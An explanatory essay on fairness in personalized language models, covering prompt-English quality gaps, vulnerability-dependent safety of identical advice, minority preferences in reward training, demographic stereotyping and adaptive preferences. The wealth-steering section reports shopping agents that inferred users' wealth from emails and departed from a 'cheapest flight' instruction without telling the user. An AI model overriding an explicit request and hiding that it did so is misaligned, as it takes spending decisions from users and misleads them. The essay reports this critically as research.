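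Prompts in better English generally got better responses. Raising one aspect of a prompt by a point on a four-point scale raised the response's rating by 0.04 to 0.14 points. If the effect is linear, moving from the bottom to the top of that scale would raise the rating by 0.12 to 0.42 points, compared with about 0.21 for using a model ten times larger. Some of the gap may be unavoidable, because prompts at the lowest level of content had vague and underdeveloped ideas, and no model can supply details that a user leaves out. But better spelling and punctuation also helped, and they do not change what the user wants. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because the automatic ratings had a correlation of only 0.55 with human ones.

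These models received no information about the user beyond the prompt. They met the standard of identical responses, because anyone who sent the same prompt would have had the same chance of each answer. They still failed the standard of equal quality, because people phrased the same request differently. Removing names and profiles from a system would not correct this.

Zhou and colleagues also found that the models did not copy users' spelling mistakes but did mirror weak organization and limited vocabulary. Matching a user's style is often a reasonable way to personalize a conversation, but it is a poor choice when someone wants help writing an email because their English is weak. They want the email to be better written than their prompt.

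These newer studies differ too much from the 2024 test to show whether leading models still give less accurate answers to less educated users. They do show that giving equally good answers to users with different names, as in OpenAI's study, does not guarantee equally good answers for users who write differently.

### Who gets a response that suits them

Researchers have studied equal fit less than equal quality, partly because only the users can say what suits them. A model's default style is one source of unequal fit. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) tests chat assistants on simulated users with different needs, two of which concern brevity, namely concise replies and getting the answer first. OpenAI's models earned 97.8% of the available credit on these two needs, and models from other developers earned 77.1%. Five of the six OpenAI models typically gave first replies of 43 to 57 words, while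 the other developers' models typically gave first replies of 69 to 178 words. OpenAI's models would therefore suit a user who likes short answers even without personalization, but a user who likes long answers might have to ask for them.

Personalization could in principle even out such differences, but its average effect does not show whether it does. *Tailored to you* (2026) reports an experiment over several sessions in which some participants used a chatbot that drew on its memory of them or on their answers to a survey. They found its responses about as appropriate as a control group did, with differences below a tenth of a standard deviation. The result would be the same whether personalization had no effect on anyone or helped half the participants and annoyed the rest. To test whether personalization fits users equally well, researchers would have to compare its effect on users with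 different preferences.

### Identical advice and unequal risk

The same answer can be safe for one person and dangerous for another. *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare*, by Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, gives the example of someone who asks a model how to get in shape for a big event. The model suggests a moderate calorie deficit, a minimum of 1,200 calories a day and regular exercise. This advice is sensible for a healthy 27-year-old runner with supportive friends, but it could seriously harm an isolated 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

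To measure such risks, the researchers had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answer questions about health and money that did not mention the user's circumstances. Professionals in both fields wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability, taking into account factors such as debt, illness and isolation. An AI judge then rated the safety of each response from 1 to 7, first without a profile and then for each client. Averaged over the three models, the ratings were:

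| | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health advice | 5.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| Financial advice | 4.8 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 3.0 |

On this scale, 5 means safe and 3 means somewhat unsafe. The responses were identical for all clients, so the differences in scores come entirely from who would act on them. A safety test that doesn't account for the user would rate these responses as safe, even for the people most at risk.

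In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues tested whether the models would do better if each question included one, three or five facts about the client. For highly vulnerable clients, the rating rose from about 3 to almost 4, still a point below the judge's rating without a profile. Using the facts that professionals considered most relevant, rather than those that users said they would be most likely to mention, made little difference because the two lists were nearly the same.

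The size of these gaps is uncertain. The researchers did not check the judge's ratings against experts' ratings, and they call the study exploratory. The professionals had also designed the high-vulnerability profiles to combine several risks, so some drop was to be expected. But the ordering was the same for all three models and both subjects.

A developer could provide both identical responses and equal protection by giving everyone the answer that is safest for the teenager. The runner would then get no calorie targets, and perhaps a suggestion to see a doctor first, so the advice would fit the runner less well. Alternatively, the AI could learn more about the user, either from stored information or by asking. It could ask everyone the same question, such as "Do you have any health conditions I should know about?", and then adapt its advice to the answer. But a developer could also use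 this information against the user, for example to steer them toward higher prices.

Developers already treat some users differently for their protection. With an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI published its first dedicated tests of whether a model meets safety standards written for users under 18. According to OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, that model applies age-appropriate limits more consistently than GPT-5.6 Sol. Such limits deliberately break the rule on identical responses, since a 17-year-old and an adult may get different answers to the same prompt. They also rely on a group label, so a mature 17-year-old gets the same limits as one in crisis, and a vulnerable adult gets no extra protection from them.

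## Why conditioning fits some users worse than others

An age limit can fit a mature 17-year-old badly because the system has little information about the user beyond age. Conditioning can also fit users badly because the training data includes few people who share their tastes. Average reward may still rise in both cases, so a developer who looks only at averages will miss the users who benefit little or end up worse off.

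### Common tastes dominate training

A personalized reward model predicts the choices of many kinds of user, and most of its parameters, θ, are the same for all of them. Training minimizes the average loss over all the recorded choices. If a majority supplies 85% of the choices and a minority supplies 15%, this average is

L(θ) = 0.85 × L_majority(θ) + 0.15 × L_minority(θ)

Training settles where small changes in θ no longer lower the total. The two groups' pulls on each shared parameter then cancel out:

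0.15 × (slope of L_minority) = −0.85 × (slope of L_majority)

Suppose changing a parameter lowers one group's loss and raises the other's. A small change in the minority's favor would lower its average loss 5.7 times as much as it raised the majority's. Training doesn't make the change because the majority supplied 5.7 times as many choices. Giving each group its own parameters would remove the conflict, but the system would then have to estimate the minority's parameters from a small share of the data.

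Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, compared the accuracy of eight methods for each user. In one dataset, PersonalLLM, each of eight simulated users had the preferences of a different existing reward model. One user agreed with the majority vote only 33% of the time. A single reward model for everyone failed to capture this user's preferences, a shared personalized model captured them only partly, and training a separate model for each user did capture them. Yet the shared personalized model had the highest average accuracy, up to 6% above the separate models, so a developer who compared only averages would have picked a method that served this user worse than a separate model did.

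Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, measured the gap in larger simulated populations. In their version of PersonalLLM, 100 users drew their tastes from ten existing reward models, and the minority was the 15 users whose choices the others agreed with least. In a second dataset, 500 users each preferred one of five writing styles. An academic style had 60% of the users, a business style had 25%, and three minority styles had 5% each. The table gives the share of choices that each method predicted correctly:

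| Method | PersonalLLM, minority | PersonalLLM, majority | Styles, minority | Styles, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| Variational preference learning | 50.3% | 86.7% | 30.9% | 77.2% |
| Group preference optimization | 34.0% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% |
| P-RLHF | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| P-RLHF, minority choices weighted up | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
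| P-RLHF, then trained only on minorities | 86.7% | 74.5% | 82.7% | 49.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

On the writing styles, the single model was less accurate than chance for minority users because it had learned the majority's taste. Variational preference learning and group preference optimization, which infer a user's tastes from examples, were hardly better than the single model on styles and worse on PersonalLLM. P-RLHF, which gives the model a learned representation of each user, did much better, but it was still less accurate for the minority than for the majority, by 9 points on styles and 19 points on PersonalLLM.

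The minority users were not inherently hard to predict. When the researchers continued training P-RLHF on minority choices alone, its accuracy for these users rose to 87% and 83%, but its accuracy for the majority fell sharply, to below 50% on the writing styles.

### Helping the minority without hurting the majority

Max-min training of a shared policy accepts losses for the majority if they help the worst-off group. PAFO, short for Pareto fairness optimization, instead aims for a Pareto improvement, a change that helps at least one group and harms none. It works in three steps:

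1. Train a personalized reward model on everyone's choices. Since common tastes dominate this training, the model serves as the majority's specialist.
2. Copy that model for each minority group and continue training the copy on the group's own choices. This gives each minority a specialist.
3. Train one final model on everyone's choices, using the specialist for each user's group as its teacher.

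Let m be the gap in reward that the final model puts between the chosen and the rejected response, and let q be the probability that the specialist gives to the user's choice. The loss in the third step is

α × [−log σ(m)] + (1 − α) × [−q log σ(m) − (1 − q) log(1 − σ(m))]

The first part of the training loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The second part is smallest when the final model gives the choice the same probability as the specialist does, and α sets the balance between the two parts. The final model starts as a copy of a minority specialist. It needs no group labels after training because it relies on a representation of the user and a few of the user's past choices.

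PAFO raised accuracy for minority users without lowering average accuracy for majority users. Compared with P-RLHF, the method it builds on, PAFO raised minority accuracy by about 5 points on both datasets, and majority accuracy by 1.8 points on PersonalLLM and 0.3 points on styles. However, the majority figure for styles combines academic and business users, so accuracy could have fallen for the smaller of the two groups.

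PAFO's advantage over giving minority choices more weight is less certain. The PersonalLLM minority supplied only 300 test comparisons, so the 1.7-point difference between the two methods amounts to five comparisons. The results on styles are better evidence for PAFO, because extra weight lowered the majority's score by 2 points and PAFO did not lower it. But Zhao and colleagues tried only weights between 1.1 and 1.3, and all their users were simulated and had stable tastes.

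An accurate reward model does not guarantee equal treatment, because the reinforcement learning step can also favor some groups. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, examined this step in GRPO, a widely used algorithm. GRPO draws several responses to each prompt and calculates an advantage for each one:

advantage = (reward − average reward for this prompt) / (standard deviation for this prompt)

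Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The personalized version, P-GRPO, sorts users into clusters with similar preferences. It keeps a running average and standard deviation of all the rewards in each cluster, and measures each response against those:

advantage = (reward − cluster's average reward) / (cluster's standard deviation)

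Suppose users who want highly technical answers are hard to please, with an average reward of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Four responses sampled for one of their prompts receive rewards of 0.40, 0.42, 0.44 and 0.46. GRPO gives the first two a negative advantage because they are below the average for this prompt. P-GRPO gives all four a positive advantage, from 1.0 to 1.6, because they are above the average for these users.

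The paper argues that GRPO favors clusters whose rewards clearly separate good responses from bad ones. In its model, a reward equals a × quality + b plus random noise, where a and b depend on the cluster. Dividing by the standard deviation leaves a weaker learning signal for clusters with a small a, since noise makes up more of the variation in their rewards. It isn't clear that P-GRPO corrects this, because noise also inflates a cluster's running standard deviation. Its benefit may come from another effect, such as giving less weight to prompts on which all the responses are about equally good.

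Given four options, P-GRPO correctly predicted which film a user would watch next in 65.8% of cases, compared with 63.8% for GRPO. On book reviews and descriptions of music, a language model judge chose P-GRPO's text more often than GRPO's in every cluster, so there is no sign that P-GRPO hurt larger clusters. But the book clusters were based only on the reviews' star ratings, and the film clusters on users' age, gender and occupation. Only the music clusters reflected what people had chosen, so the results provide little evidence about users with rare tastes.

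A third remedy does leave other users worse off. *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) audited nine non-personalized reward models against the ratings in PRISM, measuring how often each model agreed with the members of a demographic group about which of two responses was better. The largest gap between two religious groups ranged from 8 to 16 percentage points across models, while gaps between genders ranged from 1 to 6. Some of the religious gaps may be due to chance, because the largest difference among ten or so groups of uneven size will be considerable even if the model treats them all alike. For one model, a gap of 10 points was not statistically significant.

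Their remedy, FaRM, starts from controversial questions that GPT-4o has answered in the role of different groups. When a reward model scores two groups' answers very differently, FaRM trains it to score them more equally. The loss is

(1 − λ) × (average squared difference between the two scores) + λ × (squared distance of the parameters from their original values)

The second part preserves what the model has already learned. With λ at 0, the model could minimize the loss by giving every response the same score. The researchers tested FaRM on two small reward models, measuring the gap between groups and the accuracy on a standard test:

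| | Gemma 2B, before | Gemma 2B, after | Llama 3B, before | Llama 3B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap between groups (points) | 5.9 | 3.4 | 5.5 | 3.1 |
| Accuracy on ordinary chat | 94.4% | 88.8% | 91.6% | 81.8% |
| Accuracy on difficult chat | 40.8% | 37.8% | 84.9% | 73.9% |
| Accuracy on safety | 49.9% | 45.4% | 92.7% | 87.5% |
| Accuracy on reasoning | 76.4% | 71.1% | 94.5% | 86.1% |

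The gap between groups shrank by more than 40%, but accuracy fell on every part of the test, by as much as 11 points. According to Li and colleagues, agreement improved for groups that the models had matched poorly and may have fallen slightly for some well-matched groups, which were often majorities. The loss of accuracy could explain part of the smaller gap, since a model that scored responses at random would agree with every group half the time. FaRM also relies on GPT-4o to imitate what, say, a Buddhist or a retired person would write, and the result may be a stereotype.

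### A label can suit the group and fail the person

Even with unlimited data, a system can serve someone badly if all it sees is a group label. Suppose that 80% of the people in some age band are type A, who want long summaries, and 20% are type B, who want short ones. For a user known only by this label, the average rewards are 0.8 for a short summary, 1 for a medium one and 3.2 for a long one. With β at 1, the best policy produces a long summary 83% of the time, a medium one 9% of the time and a short one 8% of the time. The expected rewards are:

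| What the system observes | A member of type A | A member of type B | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.74 | 1.74 | 1.74 |
| The group label | 3.42 | 0.39 | 2.82 |
| The exact type | 3.79 | 3.79 | 3.79 |

The label raises the group's average reward by more than 60% but cuts a type B member's reward by more than three quarters. This happens even though the system has the exact make-up of the group and follows the best policy for the information it has. The label would lower type B members' reward whenever they made up less than about 48% of the group.

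A comparison of group averages would not detect this problem. Suppose a second age band has the opposite mix, with 80% type B and 20% type A. Both groups then have an average reward of 2.82, so the system meets the standard of equal fit between groups. Yet a fifth of the people in each group get a reward of 0.39, far less than they would get if the system ignored age.

In this example the group as a whole gains, but in practice it may not. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, show that adding group attributes to a prediction model can make its predictions worse for an entire group. In medical prediction tasks, they found that models often failed to improve for at least one of the groups whose members had supplied personal data. They propose conditions for using such attributes fairly, which a developer can check by training one more model.

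### What labels do to current models

A language model has no access to the true make-up of each group, so it has to rely on associations it learned in training. Occhipinti and colleagues tested whether these associations are accurate. They first had 23 models rate texts without any information about the rater, then told each model to answer as a member of a particular group and checked whether its ratings moved closer to that group's.

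Labels helped 10 of the 11 base models. Among the 12 instruction-tuned models, they helped five, made no difference to two and hurt five, so the average effect was close to zero. That average combined opposite effects on different groups. Labels improved these models' match with White raters, men, and people with a high-school education or a college degree, but worsened it for Black and Asian raters, women, and people with graduate degrees. The paper describes this as a shift toward majority groups and away from minority ones, where "minority" means the groups disadvantaged by known biases in language models.

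The harm was greatest when models judged how offensive a comment was. Telling an instruction-tuned model to answer as a Black rater lowered its match with Black raters by 0.074, equivalent to moving about 30% of the probability one point further from their ratings on the five-point scale. Combining race and gender labels did more harm, lowering the match with Black women by 0.087.

To find out why, the researchers compared two numbers for each group. One is how far the group's average rating differs from the average of all raters, and the other is how far the label moved the models' ratings. If models understood the groups, the two would be about equal. On a scale from 0 to 1, the figures for instruction-tuned models were:

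| Group | Offensiveness, true difference | Offensiveness, shift from label | Politeness, true difference | Politeness, shift from label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 | −0.001 | +0.051 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 | +0.028 | +0.003 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 | −0.027 | +0.029 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 | +0.005 | +0.020 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 | +0.001 | +0.009 |

Black raters found the comments more offensive than other people did, but models given the label overstated the difference by about 50%. Women rated the comments almost exactly as everyone else did, yet the models predicted that women would find them more offensive. The Asian label moved the models' politeness ratings in the wrong direction.

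Exaggeration alone would not explain why the match with Black raters got worse. If the models had started at the average of all raters, their ratings would have been 0.052 too low without the label and only 0.028 too high with it, so the match would have improved. The label could make the match worse because instruction-tuned models tended to move up and away from the human ratings, which suggests that they already rated the comments as too offensive. Base models may have improved mainly because their ratings started too high and labels tended to lower them. A better score after adding a label is therefore weak evidence that a model understands the group. This matters for training as well as for judging text, because researchers often simulate users by giving a language model a demographic description.

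Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, examined how conditioning affects individuals within a group. They had seven models predict how each of 1,000 people in the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs and values, answered 55 questions. The models received either no information about the person, a profile with details such as age, education and occupation, or a conversation.

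The researchers defined the center of each group as its median answer to every question. They then counted how often a model's predictions for a person were closer to the center than the person's own answers were. If you replaced each person's answers with those of another member of the group, this would happen about 50% of the time. The results for four of the models were:

| | Closer to center, with profile | Closer to center, with conversation | Correlation with own answers, no information | Same, with profile | Same, with career conversation |
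|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 80.8% | 32.4% | 0.584 | 0.613 | 0.539 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 83.2% | 71.7% | 0.558 | 0.617 | 0.603 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.8% | 40.0% | 0.547 | 0.606 | 0.532 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 55.3% | 43.8% | 0.336 | 0.605 | 0.527 |

For 80.8% of people, GPT-5.1 used their profile to produce answers that were more typical of their group than their real answers were. The shift was toward each person's own group. The researchers compared the true group labels with 10,000 random shuffles, and the true labels gave higher rates than chance would explain for GPT-5.1 and four other models, on all six attributes tested.

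But a rate above 50% is not in itself a mistake, because if a demographic profile is all you know about someone, your best guess is close to the center of their group. An ideal predictor would therefore have a rate near 100%. The profile also made GPT-5.1's predictions slightly more accurate on average, as the label does in the summary example. The test shows that a profile leads models to treat people as typical members of their groups, which fits atypical members poorly.

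### Individual histories as an alternative

One alternative is for a system to learn from each person's own behavior and ignore group labels. This works very well in the summary example. Suppose a member of the group that is 80% type A picks a short summary over a long one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this user is type B rises from 20% to 93%. If the user is type B, the expected reward from the next summary rises from 0.39 to 3.71, almost as high as if the system knew the user's type.

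Tests with real ratings gave similar results. In *Beyond Demographics* (2025), training language models on a person's own ratings made their predictions of that person's judgments better by a relatively large margin. Giving the models the person's gender, age, race and education did not significantly help.

The survey experiment also seems to support the reply, since GPT-5.1's rate fell from 80.8% with a profile to 32.4% with a conversation. But its predictions became less accurate as they moved away from the group's center. Their correlation with people's own answers was 0.539 after a conversation about careers and 0.574 after one about investments, both lower than with no information. The conversations may have held little useful evidence, because GPT-5 had written the users' side from their demographic profiles.

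Zhong and colleagues also tested four models with 80 real conversations from PRISM, and three again gave less typical answers than they did with a profile. The simulated users therefore can't be the only cause, but the test measured only how far answers were from the center, not whether they were accurate. The form of the stored information may also matter. In a preliminary experiment, GPT-5.1's rate rose from 81% to 93% when the researchers added notes about a user's values, like those an assistant's memory might hold, to a demographic profile. These notes were closely tied to demographics, so they may have worked like another such label.

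A system needs more history to identify an unusual user than a common one. Suppose two kinds of user prefer opposite answers by one point of reward, so each picks its favorite 73% of the time. Every choice multiplies or divides the odds that a user is of one kind by 2.7, and the natural logarithm of the odds for the user's true kind rises by 0.46 per choice on average. A user from a 20% minority starts at odds of 1 to 4, so the system needs about three choices to reach even odds, compared with about ten for a user from a 1% minority.

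*PersonaFactor* (2026) found that performance rises quickly with the first few items of a user's history and then levels off. In *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026), a method scored 0.560 on a classification task with one past record from each new user and 0.621 with their full history. A film fan with three past ratings therefore gets some benefit, but *Learning Robust Personalized Prompts for LLM-Driven Sequential Recommendation* (2026) found that users with short histories gain less from personalization than those with longer ones. These results are averages over users, so they don't show how much history someone with rare tastes needs.

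Dong and colleagues tried giving each new user the reward model of the existing user with the closest preferences, but this was only slightly better than using one model for everyone. Borrowing a model works badly when nobody in the data is much like the new user, which is usually the case for people with rare tastes. With 30 to 300 choices per person, a method trained to learn from small samples came close to the accuracy of models trained on a user's full data. That is still more choices than most people will supply, including the participants in PRISM.

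Until a system has enough history on a user, it has to rely on other information. *CoPersona* (2026) lists the common solutions as side information about the user and data from similar users. *From Personal to Collective* (2025) gave a model a memory of patterns shared by the whole population. This improved results for the least active quarter of users by up to 18%, because the system treated them more like everyone else.

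Some systems fall back on gender when they have little data. *LLM-Derived Priors for Thompson Sampling in Cold-Start Comment Recommendation* (2026) tested an algorithm that chooses which comments to show, using a language model's estimates as a starting point. A version that based these estimates on gender raised the click rate most for comments that had already been shown 10 to 49 times, and its advantage shrank as real feedback accumulated. In this study the comments were new rather than the users, but a starting guess about a person has the same kind of influence when there is little other data.

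The choice of fallback can therefore matter most to the people the system knows least about. In the summary example, a new type B user does much better if the system falls back on the population average rather than the label, although the label is better for the group as a whole.

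## When the system acts on what it infers about the user

Every way of conditioning on the user involves guesswork, whether the system uses a group label or a long history of choices. A guess can conflict with what the user has asked for, and both can conflict with what would be good for the user. The formula for the best policy does not settle these conflicts, because it contains one reward per user and does not specify whether that reward represents what the user asks for, what the system predicts the user wants, or what would benefit the user.

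### Instructions, inferred preferences and interests

An instruction is what the user says they want. An inferred preference is the system's estimate of what they want, based on their behavior or traits. A user's interest is what would make their life go better, whether or not they want it. For example, a traveler might ask for the cheapest flight, have a history of paying for comfort, and have a back injury that makes a cramped seat a bad idea.

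When an instruction conflicts with an inferred preference, the system should normally follow the instruction. The instruction is usually better evidence of what the user wants, since a user booking a trip knows about that trip and the system only has data on earlier ones. The user can also see and correct an instruction, while a wrong inference may go unnoticed. And users should decide how to spend their own money, even if the system could predict their decision.

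Inferences are most useful when the user hasn't said what they want. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that if a model automatically applies the preferences it has learned, people don't have to keep rewriting their prompts to get the same behavior. It adds that this respects their autonomy to define their own values, though that is true only if they can overrule what the model has learned.

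A user's instruction should change the reward itself, not just the system's estimate of the user's type. Suppose a system assigns a 90% probability to type A, whose users want long summaries, and 5% each to types B and C. The user then asks for a shorter summary, which 5% of type A users, 80% of type B and 40% of type C would do. By Bayes' rule, the probability of type A falls to 43%, but with β at 1 the system's most likely response is still a long summary (43%, compared with 36% for a short one). The mistake is to assume that a type A user who asks for a short summary still wants a long one. The reward r(x, y, u) depends on the prompt x as well as the type u, so it can account for the request directly.

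Users also differ in which inferences they welcome. *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026) examined how AI advice changes when users disclose that they are autistic. Participants often disagreed about whether the changes were harmful bias or helpful personalization. The paper therefore recommends letting users control how a disclosure affects the advice, including by blocking its use. It also warns that a long series of clarifying questions would burden users.

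Behavior is a particularly poor guide to what people want when they act on impulse. Suppose someone at work plays calm music for 20 minutes at a time, but listens for an hour and gets less done whenever the app plays a favorite singer. An app that maximizes listening time will keep playing the singer. According to the model in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, this user would have to refuse the singer more than two thirds of the time before calm music produced more listening. Each refusal means less enjoyment now but better recommendations later, so users who look far enough ahead can steer the algorithm. Other users end up behaving in ways that serve the algorithm's objective. Adding a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to reject a song, greatly reduces how far ahead users have to look.

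### Steering by wealth

AI agents that shop for a user can infer how much that user is able to spend. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this inference changes what the agents recommend, using 325,000 trials with 13 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen families. In each trial, an agent searched a fixed list of 200 flights, health insurance plans or doctoral programs and recommended five. The 32 invented users, all named Alex, covered every combination of finances (wealthy or in trouble), job, health, recent life events and neighborhood.

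The researchers measured the gap between the average price of the options recommended to wealthy users and to poor users who made the same requests. Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthy users in every area where they gave enough valid answers. Claude Opus 4.8 showed the largest effect overall. The gaps for four of the models, in dollars, were:

| What the agent could see | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 |
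|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights: full profile | 198 | 177 | 107 | 92 |
| Flights: profile without employment | 224 | 197 | 117 | 123 |
| Flights: profile without finances | 4 | 17 | −11 | −1 |
| Flights: ten emails, no profile | 59 | 91 | 23 | 41 |
| Flights: two emails, no profile | 248 | 175 | 68 | 149 |
| Insurance per month: full profile | 284 | 217 | 191 | 122 |
| Insurance per month: profile without employment | 317 | 246 | 210 | 171 |
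| Insurance per month: profile without finances | −9 | −3 | −1 | −14 |

The agents could tell from the emails who was wealthy, even without a profile. For example, an email about a tax filing mentioned capital gains of $847,000 in the wealthy version and wages of $31,400 in the other. When the agents could see only the subject lines, which were the same for both groups, no model showed a significant gap. Some gaps were larger after two emails than after ten, probably because the agents opened the financial emails first and the later emails weakened the impression those gave. When Gemini 2.5 Flash could open only two emails, it chose the two financial ones in 97% of trials.

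Hiding employment data widened GPT-5.5's insurance gap by 40%, from $122 to $171 a month. An agent may judge a user by several signals, so hiding a sensitive one can give the others more weight. For instance, if it weighed finances, job and neighborhood equally, hiding the job would raise the weight on finances from a third to a half.

Hiding financial data nearly closed the gaps, but it would probably work less well for real users. The invented users combined every level of wealth with every kind of job and neighborhood, so nothing else in a profile was a clue to the hidden finances. In real life, executives tend to have more money than hourly workers, and homes cost more in some neighborhoods than in others. An agent that can't see a user's bank balance could still use job and address as proxies for wealth.

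### When a gap shows harm

A price gap alone does not show that anyone is worse off, as Priyanshu and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a direct flight costs $150 more than one with a stop and saves three hours. A traveler who values an hour at $80 gains $90 by flying direct, and one who values an hour at $20 loses $90. If the first traveler is wealthy and the second is poor, recommending the direct flight to the first and the cheaper flight to the second serves both well.

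The same gap could also come from bad recommendations to either group. Compared with the flights agents recommended when they knew nothing about the user, flights for wealthy users cost $85 more on average and flights for poor users cost $51 less. The wealthy users might be paying for comfort they don't want. With insurance, the agents gave wealthier users more comprehensive plans with lower deductibles, so a poor user with a chronic illness might get too little coverage. The study did not measure how satisfied users would be, and average prices don't show which group, if either, got bad recommendations.

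A gap that persists when a user asks for the cheapest flight is different, because that user has already decided how to trade comfort against price. The five cheapest flights are the same for everyone, so an agent that followed the instruction would show no gap. Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones, a gap of $208. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 came much closer to following the instruction, with gaps of $21 and $20. The agents rarely mentioned that they had weighed anything besides cost, so the user would have had no reason to look for a cheaper flight.

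The researchers suspect that the agents read "cheapest" as the cheapest option that suits someone with the user's means. A dollar limit is less open to interpretation, and it brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some of that reduction is arithmetic, because the cheapest flight cost $91 and the average prices of flights under $200 therefore can't differ by more than $109.

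All of this comes from invented users who each made a single request, whereas a real user could reply that the flight is too expensive. But the instruction test doesn't require knowing what real users would have liked, because they have already said what they want.

### Preferences shaped by disadvantage

In the same study, agents tended to recommend higher-ranked doctoral programs to wealthy students and fully funded ones to poor students. Many poor students might choose the funded programs themselves. A recommendation can therefore match a student's preference because the student's lack of money shaped both.

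Adaptive preferences are preferences that people form in response to what is available to them. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes*, first published in 1983, takes its title from the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox thinks they are sour only because he can't have them, so his opinion cannot justify keeping them from him. Yet if satisfying wants were all that mattered, nobody would lose anything when someone kept them from him. The foreword to Elster's book adds that if preferences adapted without limit, they would give no guidance, because people would be satisfied with whatever we did.

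Elster was interested in how an unconscious drive changes what a person wants. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum were more concerned with deprivation. Their capability approach assesses people's lives by what they are able to do and be, rather than by how satisfied they are. Ingrid Robeyns, in *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, quotes Sen's remark that a hungry, sick and homeless person can still rank high in happiness after learning "to take pleasure in small mercies". Nussbaum, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, a chapter of her book *Women and Human Development*, describes an Indian woman named Vasanti who stayed for years in an abusive marriage. Vasanti thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also something women have to put up with. She later left her husband and began helping other women report abuse to the police.

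Some evidence suggests that disadvantage shapes choices in this way. Robeyns describes Tania Burchardt's analysis of a study that followed people born in Britain in 1970. The analysis found that among 16-year-olds who were able to stay in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced whether they chose to. However, Robeyns also cites David Clark, who found only limited support for the adaptation argument in research on poorer countries.

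*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) applies this problem to AI. It argues that preferences are a poor target for a general assistant because they change and because people construct them from their values and circumstances. One response is to aim for informed preferences, meaning what a person would want if they knew more or had thought longer. This works when someone has made a mistake, but less well when an oppressive or addictive environment has changed what they value, because more information may not reverse the change.

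Learning from such preferences could perpetuate a disadvantage. Suppose two students would each get a benefit of 4 from attending a selective university and 1 from attending a local college. The first student's choices reflect these values. The second grew up believing that selective universities are not for people like her, so her choices imply values of 0 for the university and 1 for the college. If the reference policy suggests both equally often and β is 1, a system that has learned these preferences suggests the university to the first student 95% of the time and to the second 27%. Measured by actual benefit, the expected reward is 3.86 for the first student and 1.81 for the second.

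The system would have little chance to discover its mistake. If it rarely suggests the university to the second student, she has few chances to reconsider, and each time she picks the college she confirms the estimate. If the system also applies what it learns from her to others from the same neighborhood, it will suggest the college to students who never lowered their expectations. Max-min would not help either, because it gives priority to people with low measured rewards, and someone who has learned to be content with little looks well off by that measure.

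*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a related danger it calls value lock-in. A system that learns only from a user's past preferences gives no weight to their future selves. In the paper's simulations, tying the AI more strongly to past preferences made the population worse off, although quickly updating the AI's picture of the user could offset part of the loss. Faster updates would help someone whose views are already changing, but not the student whose experience with the system gives her no reason to change hers.

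### The paternalism objection

If an AI system should not simply give people what they want, it needs some other idea of what is good for them. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which argues for AI that supports human flourishing, asks when a system may resist a user's stated preferences for their longer-term good. It also asks who has the standing to define that good: individuals, communities, AI companies or democratic institutions. A company that overrides its users' wishes for the users' own good has a great deal of power over them, and it may be wrong about what benefits them.

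Outsiders often misjudge adaptive preferences. The philosopher Serene Khader, as Robeyns summarizes her, warns that an observer may blame a person's psychology for what is really a lack of options, miss a sensible trade-off between two goods, or fail to recognize a good life in an unfamiliar culture or class. The student who prefers the local college, for example, may want to live at home and care for a parent. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many preferences that do adapt to circumstances are fully rational, and that the test is how the person herself appraises them.

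Such judgments are hard to avoid by correcting preferences with a neutral formula. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, point out that putting career before relationships looks the same in the data whether it comes from ambition or from social pressure. Economists have proposed leaving out choices made under conditions such as addiction, or asking what people would choose with full information. But someone still has to decide which conditions to exclude and which information matters, and preferences alone do not settle either question.

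One reply to the paternalism objection is that a system that simply follows preferences also influences people. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) cites feminist and critical race scholarship on how inequality shapes preferences about work, risk and standing up for oneself, and concludes that interactive systems are never neutral. Suppose a woman who has learned not to ask for much wants help with an email about her salary. An assistant that has learned this preference from her will draft a modest request, which makes a modest raise more likely. Any other draft would also have an effect.

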